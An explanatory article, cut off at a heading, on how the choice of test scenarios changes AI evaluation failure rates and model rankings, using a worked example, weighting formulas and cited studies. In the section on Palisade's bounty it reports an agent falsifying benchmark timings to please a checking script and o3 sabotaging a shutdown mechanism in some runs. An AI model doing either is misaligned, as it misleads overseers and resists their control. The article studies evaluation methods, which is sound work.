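# How the choice of test scenarios shapes the results of AI evaluations

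## What it means to select test scenarios

An AI evaluation tests how an AI model behaves by putting it into a set of situations, such as questions from a user or tasks on a simulated computer, and judging what it does in each. Developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, buyers use them to choose between products, and regulators increasingly ask for them. The public mostly sees the results as a single figure, such as a 5% failure rate or a rank of third out of ten. These figures depend on which situations the evaluators chose.

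OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, contains two very different failure rates for harassment. For one test, OpenAI built conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. GPT-5.5 stayed within the rules in 82.2% of these, a failure rate of about 17.8%. For the other, OpenAI took conversations that broadly represented recent traffic, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply, and estimated that about 0.056% of its turns would potentially break the harassment policy. The first rate is about three hundred times the second. Part of the gap arises because the first rate covers only conversations in the harassment test, while the second covers turns on every subject, but that difference also results from the choice of scenarios. OpenAI states that error rates on the first test do not represent average traffic.

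### Scenarios, pools and selection rules

A scenario is one test case: a prompt, a conversation or a simulated environment used to judge a model's behaviour. The simplest is a single question, while longer ones can branch. Many of the conversations in *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a set of behaviour tests, have trigger conditions that determine whether a follow-up turn takes place, so two models can have different conversations within the same scenario. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents, models that act through software tools, in a sandbox with five simulated tools. One of their scenarios gives the agent three tool calls to plan a four-step itinerary. Another asks it to send out confidential material, on the pretext that the legal department wants an outside auditor to have it. Each of their scenarios specifies what counts as success and which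 actions the agent must not take.

Much of the literature uses narrower terms. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and metrics that a research community uses to compare models. A dataset consists of instances, each of which typically pairs an input with the desired output. A scenario is an instance in a looser sense, because tests of behaviour often have no single desired output. A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether the response was acceptable.

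A run is one attempt by a model at a scenario. Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model may pass a scenario on one run and fail it on the next. Each scenario therefore has a failure probability for each model. The failure rate on a set of scenarios is the share of runs that the judge marks as failures, whereas the failure rate in use is the share of real interactions in which the model fails.

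The pool is all the candidate scenarios, and a selection rule is the stated procedure for choosing which ones enter the test. The rule could be a random draw, a quota for each topic, or a ranking by difficulty with a cut-off. Any rule gives each scenario an inclusion probability, which is its chance of entering the test, from 0 to 1.

A selection rule can change the failure rate, the ranking of the models, and the list of failures that testers find, and these can change independently. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) tested two models on 5,694 prompts, running each prompt five times and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times. The number of prompts with at least one failure rose from 771 to 1,554 for one model and from 84 to 290 for the other, while the share of failing responses barely changed. The prompts stayed the same, so the increase came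 from the extra runs, but it shows that someone who reads only the failure rate can miss a doubling in the number of known problems.

### Three grounds for choosing

Selection by vulnerability means choosing scenarios because one or more models fail, or are likely to fail, on them. A reference model is a model whose failures or answers guided the choice. For a jailbreak test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI instructed attacker models to write prompts that would get past the refusals of GPT models. Testers who choose scenarios this way can then score the scenarios on fresh runs, which are separate from the runs that guided the choice.

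"Vulnerability" in this sense depends on both the scenario and the model, because a prompt that defeats one model may not affect another. On the jailbreak prompts, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, as OpenAI expected, because the attackers had aimed the prompts at earlier models. The Astra document also covers vulnerable users, in its tests for users under 18, and software vulnerabilities, in its account of the model's ability to find security flaws, but the word means neither here. A conversation with a distressed teenager involves a vulnerable person, but it doesn't belong in a set that testers select by vulnerability if every model handles it well.

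Selection by diversity means choosing scenarios because they differ from one another or cover many categories. Testers may take a fixed number from each topic, or drop one of two scenarios that test nearly the same thing. They don't need to know which systems fail which scenarios. Qi and colleagues set a minimum of 14 scenarios for each of five properties, including robustness and safety, so that a different verdict on one scenario would change a property's score by at most eight percentage points.

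Representative sampling means drawing scenarios at random so that each kind appears as often as it does in real use. It requires a record of real use, such as the traffic that OpenAI resampled for GPT-5.5, and few people outside AI companies have one.

Most test sets mix these grounds. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, human raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.35 for clarity and 3.86 for plausibility in real use. The lower plausibility score reflects some deliberate attacks the designers included as stress tests, alongside more ordinary situations.

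### One pool, five rules

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 scenarios of four types. Routine requests are tasks like summarising an email. Ambiguous instructions leave something important open, such as "tidy up this folder" without saying whether to delete anything. Conflicting goals mean the model cannot satisfy one instruction without neglecting another. Misleading documents contain false statements that the model should notice. There are two models, A and B. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that each model's probability of failure depends only on the scenario's type.

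| Type of scenario | Number in the pool | Share of real use | Failure probability of A | Failure probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 800 | 95% | 1% | 2% |
| Ambiguous instructions | 120 | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Conflicting goals | 60 | 0.9% | 50% | 20% |
| Misleading documents | 20 | 0.1% | 20% | 60% |

Five testers now evaluate both models, each with a different rule.

| Selection rule | Failure rate of A | Failure rate of B | Better model |
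|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by real use | 1.8% | 2.5% | A |
| All 1,000 scenarios counted equally | 5.4% | 5.2% | B |
| The 60 scenarios where A is weakest | 50% | 20% | B |
| The 20 scenarios where B is weakest | 20% | 60% | A |
| Equal numbers of each type | 20.3% | 23% | A |

Model A's figure in the first row is 0.95 × 1% + 0.04 × 10% + 0.009 × 50% + 0.001 × 20% = 1.82%. The second row uses shares of the pool instead of shares of real use: 0.80 × 1% + 0.12 × 10% + 0.06 × 50% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.4%.

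The models are the same in every row, yet A's rate ranges from 1.8% to 50% and B's from 2.5% to 60%, and the better model changes from row to row. These differences are not due to chance, because the table uses exact probabilities. Each tester would approach these rates after a very large number of fresh runs.

The lists of failures differ just as much. A tester who wants equal numbers can take at most 20 scenarios of each type, or 80 in total, because the pool has only 20 misleading documents. Each misleading document is then certain to be included, while each routine request has a 2.5% chance. With one run per scenario, model A fails about 16 times on average: ten times on conflicting goals, four on misleading documents, twice on ambiguous instructions and hardly ever on routine requests. If the tester instead draws 80 cases in proportion to real use, A fails once or twice, and the draw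 has only about an 8% chance of including any misleading documents. The 60 scenarios where A is weakest yield about 30 failures, all of one type, so a developer who worked from that list alone would not learn that A also fails on misleading documents.

### The general formula

All five rows come from one formula. Write *p*(*m*, *s*) for the probability that model *m* fails on scenario *s*, and *w*(*s*) for the weight that the selection rule gives to that scenario. The failure rate that the test yields on average is then

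*R*(*m*) = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*m*, *s*) ÷ Σ *w*(*s*)

where both sums run over the whole pool. This is a weighted average of per-scenario failure probabilities. The model supplies the probabilities and the rule supplies the weights. A scenario outside the test set has weight zero. If the rule draws a fixed number of scenarios at random and counts them equally, *w*(*s*) is the inclusion probability.

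In the example, weighting by real use gives the 800 routine requests 95% of the total weight and the 20 misleading documents 0.1%, so one routine request counts about 24 times as much as one misleading document. If each type instead gets the same total weight, one misleading document counts 40 times as much as one routine request.

Qi and colleagues use the same expression, but with scores for their five properties instead of a failure probability. They note that weighting scenarios in proportion to real use estimates average behaviour in deployment, while giving extra weight to high-consequence scenarios assesses risk. In their data, the model Qwen3-8B failed 4 of 24 scenarios, or 16.7%. When they weighted each scenario by severity from 1 to 5, the same four failures made up 17 of 81 points, or 21%.

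A's overall failure rate is a weighted average of its rates on single scenarios, so no selection from this pool can push it below 1% or above 50%. The gap between two models is likewise a weighted average of their gaps on single scenarios. In the example, A's failure probability minus B's is −1 percentage point on routine requests, 0 on ambiguous instructions, +30 on conflicting goals and −40 on misleading documents. Because some of these gaps are positive and others negative, either model can come out ahead, depending on the weights. If A failed less often than B on every scenario, no selection rule could put B ahead.

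Counting every scenario equally is also a choice of weights, and it leaves that choice to whoever filled the pool. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026), a paper on comparisons across many published benchmarks, points out that under equal weighting, a benchmark that appears twice in the list gets extra weight. The same is true of scenarios. B was narrowly ahead in the original example pool, but if someone adds a copy of each of the 20 misleading documents and counts all 1,020 scenarios equally, A's rate becomes 5.7% and B's 6.3%.

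The formula takes the failure probabilities as given, but in practice they depend on more than the model. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that harm rates change with the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling, even when the model stays the same. The scoring rule can have a large effect. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) combined every prompt set with every scorer from five safety benchmarks and tested 13 models. For identical responses to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, the share judged unsafe was about 97% under its own scorer and about 12% under the strictest of the others. Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved the rates more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), though they call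 this comparison suggestive because the sample is small. So when two published failure rates disagree, the choice of scenarios is only one possible reason.

### How large the effect is in real evaluations

The example pool exaggerates the effect to make the mechanism visible. The closest real counterpart to the table of five rules is an experiment in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025). The paper built test sets of 1,000 questions by four rules: a plain random draw, a draw balanced by subject, and two draws that copied the subject mix of well-known evaluations. It repeated this 100 times and scored 15 models. Between rules, a model's accuracy varied by an average of 3.39 percentage points in English and 4.95 in Korean. These differences are small compared with the gap in OpenAI's harassment figures, probably because none of the four rules selected questions based on which ones the models got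 wrong. Rankings were less stable. In English, 53.3% of the comparisons between a model's ranks under two different rules showed a statistically significant difference.

Scores can also change considerably while the ranking of models stays mostly the same. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests whether models judge correctly how urgently a patient needs care, using cases from several sources. Leaving out one source at a time changed individual scores by up to 13.5 percentage points, but the best and worst models kept their places every time, and no model moved more than five ranks. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a similar pattern when they varied prompts and scorers together. The safest and least safe models hardly changed rank, while one mid-ranked finance model ranged over nine of the 13 places.

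Two models can switch order when each is better at a different kind of question, as A and B are. This was common in the question pool of *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic*, where 29.5% of all pairs of models ranked in the opposite order on science questions and on questions about art and sports.

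## Deciding what the result must show and assembling the pool

Because the choice of scenarios can decide which of two models looks better, testers should write down the claim they want to support before they choose any. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests reading an AI evaluation as scientists read a laboratory experiment, by asking what it measured and which claims that supports. For example, testers may plant mistakes in published lab protocols and check whether a model finds them. Even if that test is sound, a good score doesn't directly show that the model could help someone work out why their own experiment failed.

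### Five claims

Most evaluations aim to support one of five claims, and each calls for a different selection rule.

| Claim | Rule that suits it | What goes wrong with other rules |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen | Selection by vulnerability | A random draw will probably miss a rare failure |
| Certain kinds of failure exist | Selection by diversity | Selection by vulnerability can return one kind many times over, and a random draw returns mostly common kinds |
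| The model fails this often in use | Representative sampling | Selection by vulnerability overstates the rate, and selection by diversity gives each category a weight unrelated to its share of use |
| One model is safer than another | The same scenarios for both, chosen without regard to which of them fails and weighted for the intended use | Choosing from one model's failures counts against that model |
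| A known fault is gone | The scenarios that exposed the fault, close variants of them, and a separate set of other tasks | A random draw may not contain the fault at all, before or after the repair |

Reproducing a failure once is enough to show that it can happen. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure raises a false alarm 1% of the time, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by about 100. If the failure is rare, a test that doesn't find it hardly changes those odds, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 500.

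A claim about how often a harm occurs needs a denominator. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for such questions: how many harmful events occur per period among a given group exposed to a given risk? Its example is about conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is in how many of these, per calendar year, the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. A raw count of reported incidents can't answer this, because it also rises when more people use chatbots or when journalists pay more attention.

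The claim also determines how many scenarios a test needs. By Kaur's calculation, a model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing all of 299 independent scenarios. If the model fails 0.01% of the time, the test needs 29,956 scenarios to meet the same standard. Comparing models is harder, and a test needs about 3,679 scenarios per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

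To show that a fault is gone, testers need fresh runs from before and after the repair, since a scenario that failed by chance may pass the next time even without the repair. They also need to look for new faults. Anthropic describes how teams without evaluations wait for complaints, fix the bug and hope that nothing else got worse.

After the model Qwen3-8B failed four of 24 scenarios, Qi and colleagues marked all tool outputs as untrusted data and added a confirmation step before risky actions. The model then failed only one of the same scenarios and did not start refusing legitimate requests. The researchers next added these safeguards to 13 other models and ran 100 scenarios, 76 of them new. All 13 improved, but the severity-weighted failure rate of Qwen3-32B fell only from 46.2% to 44.3%. Most of its failures came from direct user requests, which the safeguards were not designed to stop.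 This weakness had already appeared in the original 24 scenarios, where the one remaining failure was a direct user request to send confidential data.

### A bounty for vivid failures

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI agents, ran a competition in August and September 2025 to collect proof that certain failures can happen. It paid $250 to $1,000 for examples of agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) lists the competition's eight criteria. The first is "viral potential", meaning that the scenario must be interesting enough for people to share. The threat must also be clear to non-experts, the harm real, the case new, and the story short enough to tell in two or three sentences. The remaining criteria are realistic capabilities, a plausible situation, and misbehaviour that arises without contrived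 prompts. The organisers ran the submissions with an agent built on OpenAI's o3, had a model judge the logs, and then reviewed the examples themselves, choosing nine winners from 295 submissions.

In one winning case, the prompt asked the agent to compare the speed of three algorithms and to get a high score from a checking script. The agent read the script, which rewarded a large speed gap between two of the algorithms. It then reported 5.21 seconds for an algorithm that had taken 0.7 seconds. This is good evidence that such an agent can falsify results, and it is easy to see why that matters.

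The competition can't show how often agents do this. About 3% of submissions (nine out of 295) won a prize, but contributors could revise a scenario until it met the criteria, as Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge. Under the novelty criterion, contributors were told to avoid well-known cases such as cheating at chess, so a failure could miss out on a prize because it was common. Some winning prompts contain nudges, which are printed in red in the report. The organisers did not try other wordings, so the effect of the nudges is unknown.

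Estimating a failure rate requires repeated runs, even for a single scenario. The report cites an earlier test of this kind, in which o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. That 7% applies to one situation and does not measure how often users put o3 in it.

### The estimand

In statistics, the estimand is the quantity a researcher wants to know, and the estimate is the number a study produces. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a drug trial. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. These figures describe the participants. The claim that the drug is better also covers patients outside the trial, so it depends on which population the researchers have in mind.

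The same applies to jailbreak tests, which usually report an attack success rate. To say what this rate estimates, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend specifying a "probabilistic threat model" with three parts:

- **Success criteria** define which responses to a given prompt count as undesirable. They stand for the ideal verdict, such as that of an expert applying a company's policy, which the judge in the actual test only approximates.
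- **A goal distribution** gives the probability of each harmful request. The prompts in the test are supposed to be a sample from it.
- **Conditions** cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For example, the attacker may be able to develop attacks on the target model itself, or only on a different one.

Testers must also decide how to combine repeated attempts at the same goal, which matters especially when they compare success rates. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

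*α* = Σ *D*(*g*) × *p*(*g*)

where the sum runs over all goals *g*, *D*(*g*) is the probability of a goal, and *p*(*g*) is the probability that an attack succeeds under the stated conditions and criteria. It is the same weighted average as in the general formula for failure rates, with the goal distribution as the weights.

Without a goal distribution, testers don't have these weights. They can still divide successes by attempts, but the result describes only their own list. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a published test with 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Suppose a model complies with 50 of them, or 31%. If someone adds 40 prompts on a topic where the model refuses less often, and it complies with 36 of those, the rate rises to 43%. Neither rate is more correct than the other unless the testers define a goal distribution, which would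 let them check which list resembles it more closely.

*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on visibility in AI-generated answers, makes the same distinction. If testers have defined an outside population in advance, a new sample changes the estimate and perhaps its bias, but not necessarily the estimand. If the list of prompts itself defines the population, new weights change the estimand.

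The success criteria can be just as unclear. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the ten prompts on political activities in the 160-prompt test was impossible to answer without clearly violating OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A high success rate on these prompts is therefore poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

A model can pass a test and still fail often in real use. In an extreme case that Kaur describes, a model fails only on one kind of request, which hardly appears in the test but makes up nearly all real use. The test finds no failures, but the failure rate in use is close to 100%. Ruling this out requires an assumption that links the test to real use. To see how safe that assumption is, Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a similarity measure based on shared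 words, the benchmark prompts averaged 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the queries. But the queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public record of real attacks that could settle this.

### Where scenarios come from

Testers next assemble the pool of situations from which they will select tests. They can use weights later to correct the proportions of situations in the pool, but no selection rule can pick a situation that the pool lacks. Suppose missing situations make up a share *q* of real use, and the model fails at a rate *r* on the rest. Its failure rate in use could be as low as (1 − *q*) × *r*, if it fails on none of the missing situations, or as high as (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q*, if it fails on all of them. With *q* at 2% and *r* at 1%, the range is about 1% to 3%, and more runs on the same pool won't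 narrow it.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that AIME, a school mathematics competition that benchmark designers often reuse, does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built only from AIME problems therefore cannot show how well a model handles large numbers. Of the 445 benchmarks the paper reviews, 43.3% contained items written by hand, 42.6% reused items from other benchmarks, and 31.2% contained items generated by a language model. Only 17.1% used any random sampling.

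**Handwritten cases** can cover situations that rarely come up in ordinary use, but only those their writers think of. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that a set of polished expert questions will miss important failures, because real users phrase things messily and often leave their intent unclear.

**Incident reports** describe harm that someone has linked to an AI system. Before a case appears in a public database, somebody has to notice the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The report must then be picked up for the database and accepted as within its scope. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States is likely to be included, while a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably is not.

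*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, as an incomplete and unrepresentative set of AI harms. Its entries also vary in how many cases they cover. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 entries from 2025 that matched their question about self-harm, and estimated that these covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Most described a single person or a safety test, but a few summarised a widespread pattern. Randomly sampling entries would therefore not produce a random sample of cases.

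**Generated cases** take little effort to produce, since a model can write thousands from a list of topics. But they leave out whatever is not on the list and anything the model tends not to write. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) compared generated counselling dialogues with real ones. The simplest generation method produced a relatively wide range of counselling strategies and emotions, but the least variety in how conversations developed. Generating more dialogues this way may add only superficial differences.

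**Logged conversations** come closest to real use, but it matters whose use they record. WildChat, a large public collection, came from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their data. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that heavy users dominate WildChat more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, although it is probably still the best public dataset. WildChat also needs cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations from addresses that were implausibly active or probably belonged to shared networks. It also excluded everything from September 2024 onwards, to avoid most of the non-conversational activity in the later data.

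Another collection, *ShareChat* (2025), consists of conversations that users chose to make public, presumably because they found them appropriate or valuable. More than 70% are with ChatGPT and less than 1% with Claude. AI companies can avoid these problems by using their own traffic, as OpenAI does when it simulates deployment, but even complete logs don't cover features that nobody has used yet.

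Combining sources helps because each has different gaps. Goldfarb and colleagues use real prompts with minimal editing, add expert prompts for situations that users rarely raise, and fill the remaining gaps with generated ones. They lock the core set before each evaluation so that a model's performance can't influence it. The mixture is still not a representative sample, because the designers decide how much each source contributes. Labelling every scenario with its source lets testers report results for each source separately.

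### Weighing frequency against severity

A test set that mirrors real use will contain few of the rare situations in which a failure would do the most damage. Qi and colleagues propose taking both frequency and severity into account. Testers would divide all possible scenarios into regions by features such as the type of task, the tools involved and the possible consequences. For each region they would estimate the deployment relevance, which is how often such situations arise, and the risk contribution, which is how costly a failure would be. They would then choose the set of scenarios with the highest value of

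*a* × coverage + *b* × risk + *c* × combination − *d* × redundancy

Here, "combination" rewards scenarios that put several pressures on the model at once, and "redundancy" penalises near-duplicates.

Qi and colleagues call this "a design principle" and do not specify values for the four coefficients. They also did not test it in their experiments. They built synthetic scenarios and weighted them by severity, without estimating how often each situation occurs in practice.

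The details they leave open can change the outcome. In the example pool, testers could weight each scenario type by its share of real use multiplied by a severity score: 1 for routine requests, 2 for ambiguous instructions, 3 for conflicting goals and 5 for misleading documents. Model A would then do slightly better, with a weighted failure rate of 3.0% against 3.3% for model B. If the score for conflicting goals were 5 instead of 3, A's rate would be 3.8% and B's 3.6%, so B would do better. Both sets of scores are defensible, so testers should choose one before they see the results.

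## Choosing scenarios on which models fail

To select scenarios by vulnerability, testers run a model several times on every scenario in the pool, and a judge decides whether each response is a failure. The fraction of runs that fail is an estimate of the scenario's failure probability. The testers then keep either a fixed number of scenarios with the highest estimates or every scenario above a threshold, such as 50%.

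As models improve, choosing a fixed number of scenarios still fills the test, even if the model hardly ever fails on the last few chosen. With a threshold, fewer scenarios qualify, and if none do, either the model has become very good or the pool was too easy.

The number of runs limits how precise the ranking can be. With five runs, a scenario's estimated failure rate can only be a multiple of 20%. In the example pool, model A fails half the time on each of the 60 scenarios with conflicting goals, yet it would pass all five runs on about two of them.

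*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) describes such a procedure in detail. The procedure treats each run of a prompt as an independent trial, like a coin toss. Broadwater cautions that responses from the same server may be correlated, which would make the estimated failure rates less certain than they look. The rates also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. In a companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), one model's failure rate on a fixed set of prompts rose from about 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. Testers should therefore select scenarios at the temperature that users will get.

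### Production failures, human attackers and filtered exams

Many testers skip the systematic runs and start from known failures. A company can turn flagged conversations into scenarios, much as OpenAI built its harassment test for GPT-5.5 around cases that its existing models handled badly. This requires few resources and produces realistic scenarios. But the company usually has only one recorded run of each, so it doesn't know whether the model fails every time or failed once by chance.

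Another method is to ask people to make a model fail. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) discusses DynaBench, which asked a broad population of annotators to write examples that would fool a reference model. As with Palisade's bounty for vivid failures, the annotators' successes don't show how often the model fails. Broadwater makes the same point about hand-picked adversarial prompts, which help find weaknesses but don't give interpretable failure frequencies.

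*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions written by people and screened by an automatic filter. The organisers offered a prize pool of $500,000, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, the platform also tested it on o1-mini and o1-preview. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model answered it correctly, to allow for a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for example by adding answer options.

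The platform logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the filter. Expert reviewers reduced these to 6,000 candidates, as the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The 2,500 public questions and a private set came from these candidates. The organisers hold back the private set to check whether models have been tuned to the public questions.

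### What speaks for choosing failures

The main advantage of choosing scenarios on which a model fails is that a small test can produce many failures. Suppose a tester runs model A once on each scenario in the example pool and keeps the roughly 54 on which it fails. Running A on these again produces about 17 failures, while 54 scenarios drawn in proportion to real use produce about one. The first test gives a developer who wants to know how the model goes wrong far more failures to study, although finding its 54 scenarios took 1,000 runs.

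Testers can find failures with fewer runs if they predict where failures will occur. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* tested this with 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark. In five runs per prompt, the model Qwen 2.5 7B did not fail on 4,923 of them. A classifier trained on the wording of the prompts and the results of these five runs then ranked the 4,923 by risk. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, the model failed at least once on 40.8% of the tenth ranked most risky, compared with 16.0% of all 4,923.

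Testing only the tenth of prompts that the classifier ranked riskiest more deeply would have found about a quarter of the hidden failures, two and a half times as many as testing a random tenth. A much simpler method, ranking prompts by their similarity to known failures, did almost as well, finding 2.4 times as many as chance. But about three quarters of the hidden failures lay outside the classifier's top tenth, so a low risk score does not prove safety.

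The same data show that some prompts are much riskier than others. Qwen failed in about 7.5% of all runs. If every prompt had been equally risky, Qwen would have failed on practically all of them at least once in 150 runs, but it failed on only 1,554, or 27%.

Choosing scenarios that models fail also delays saturation, the point at which models score so high that a test no longer separates them. When Phan and colleagues published their exam, leading models scored above 90% on MMLU, an older, widely used test. GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the new exam, and o1 scored 8.0%.

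Harder tests also need fewer questions to detect an improvement. Bowman and Dahl note that a few thousand examples are typically enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, the same relative reduction in errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

Choosing questions that current models fail keeps a test hard only temporarily, because new models learn to answer them. GPT-5, which came out after Humanity's Last Exam, scored 25.3% on it. Scale Labs reported on its *Humanity's Last Exam* page in September 2026 that a maintained version, HLE-Rolling, had replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Such replacements keep the test useful, but scores on different versions aren't directly comparable.

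### An unchanged model that seems to improve

The most common mistake when choosing scenarios this way is to report results from the same runs used to choose them. Suppose a tester runs model A once on all 1,000 scenarios in the example pool. On average this yields 54 failures: 8 on routine requests, 12 on ambiguous instructions, 30 on conflicting goals and 4 on misleading documents. If the tester makes a test out of these 54 scenarios and reports the results of the same runs, A's failure rate is 100%, because the tester removed every scenario that A passed.

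Now the tester runs the same model on the same 54 scenarios again. The expected number of failures is

8 × 1% + 12 × 10% + 30 × 50% + 4 × 20% = 17.08

or about 32% of 54. The failure rate has fallen by 68 percentage points, though nobody has touched the model.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When people pick cases for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, their next result tends to be less extreme. Some of the 54 scenarios got in because A often fails on them, and others because A happened to fail that time. The eight routine requests got in almost entirely by chance, since A passes each of them 99% of the time.

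The general formula for failure rates gives the size of the effect. After one run, a scenario's inclusion probability is simply its failure probability *p*(*s*), because it enters the test exactly when the model fails. Putting this in as the weight gives the failure rate to expect on fresh runs:

*R* = Σ *p*(*s*)² ÷ Σ *p*(*s*)

For model A, this is 17.08 ÷ 54, the same 32%. If A failed on every scenario with the same probability of 5.4%, the fresh rate would also be 5.4%, and selecting scenarios would have made no difference. If A always failed on some scenarios and never on the others, the fresh rate would be 100%. The drop in the failure rate between the two sets of runs therefore measures how much of the selection was luck.

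The drop is smaller if the tester runs each scenario more times before choosing. If the tester runs every scenario five times and keeps those with at least three failures, about 32 scenarios remain. Model A fails in 68% of the runs used for choosing and 48% of fresh runs, so its failure rate still falls by about 20 points even though the model has not changed.

Humanity's Last Exam shows the effect on a smaller scale. Exact-answer questions were kept only if every filter model got them wrong, so those models had all scored zero on them. On the finished exam, the four models that had screened every question scored between 2.7% and 8.0%. Phan and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the models' answers, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. The change of judge from GPT-4o during filtering to o3-mini afterwards may also have contributed. The scores stayed low because most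 of the questions were too hard for these models, and because several models had to fail each question, which is less likely to happen by chance than a single failure.

The organisers decided not to filter the questions again, so those that a model now got right stayed in. They describe the low scores as "partially by design" and warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

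A developer who collects 54 scenarios on which a model failed, changes the model and runs those scenarios again will see the failure rate fall from 100% to 32% even if the change did nothing. Developers can avoid this mistake by choosing scenarios from one set of runs and reporting results from fresh runs of both the old and new models.

With a single fresh run of each of the 54 scenarios, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, is almost six percentage points. Ten fresh runs of each reduce it to less than two. The tester must also report all 54 scenarios, because dropping those that pass on the fresh runs would be a second selection with the same bias as the first. Even a correct figure of 32% describes only the chosen set, and A's failure rate in use is still 1.8%.

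### How many runs make a scenario vulnerable

Testers often call a scenario vulnerable if the model has failed on it at least once. Whether a scenario meets this definition depends heavily on how many times they run it. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a routine request with a failure probability of 1%, that chance is about 5% in five runs and 78% in 150. The table applies the formula to model A and the whole example pool.

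| Runs per scenario | Scenarios with at least one failure | Routine requests among them | Failure rate on fresh runs of these scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 8 | 32% |
| 5 | 160 | 39 | 23% |
| 150 | 823 | 623 | 6% |

After 150 runs, most of the pool has failed at least once and so counts as vulnerable, and the selected set behaves almost like the whole pool. The extra runs reveal more possible failures, but they make the selection useless for finding the worst scenarios. Testers who want those should instead set their threshold on the estimated failure probability, which becomes more accurate with every run.

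Real models show the same growth. In the AIRBench experiment, the number of prompts that Qwen failed at least once doubled from 771 in five runs to 1,554 in 150, while its overall failure rate stayed near 7.5%. The two sets of runs were independent, and seven of the 771 prompts that failed in the first set never failed in the 150 later runs.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a single run gives a misleading verdict. Four fairly small models were each given 876 harmful requests, with 20 runs per request spread over four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label.

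For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single response disagreed with the majority label from all 20 runs for about 7.5% of requests. Using three runs reduced the disagreement to 4.9%, and using ten reduced it to 2.2%. When the temperature was fixed, a single run disagreed with the majority of five runs for 1.3% of requests at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1.

These error rates probably understate the problem for anyone looking for vulnerable scenarios. If a model refuses a request 12 times out of 20 and complies 8 times, the majority label is "refuse", and a single refusal counts as a correct verdict. Yet an attacker only has to ask a few times to get the model to comply. Among the 454 combinations of model and request for which Larsen saw at least one full compliance, the median expected number of attempts needed was two. For a harm that matters even if it happens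 once, testers need the failure probability, which a majority vote can hide.

### Skills that drop out of the test

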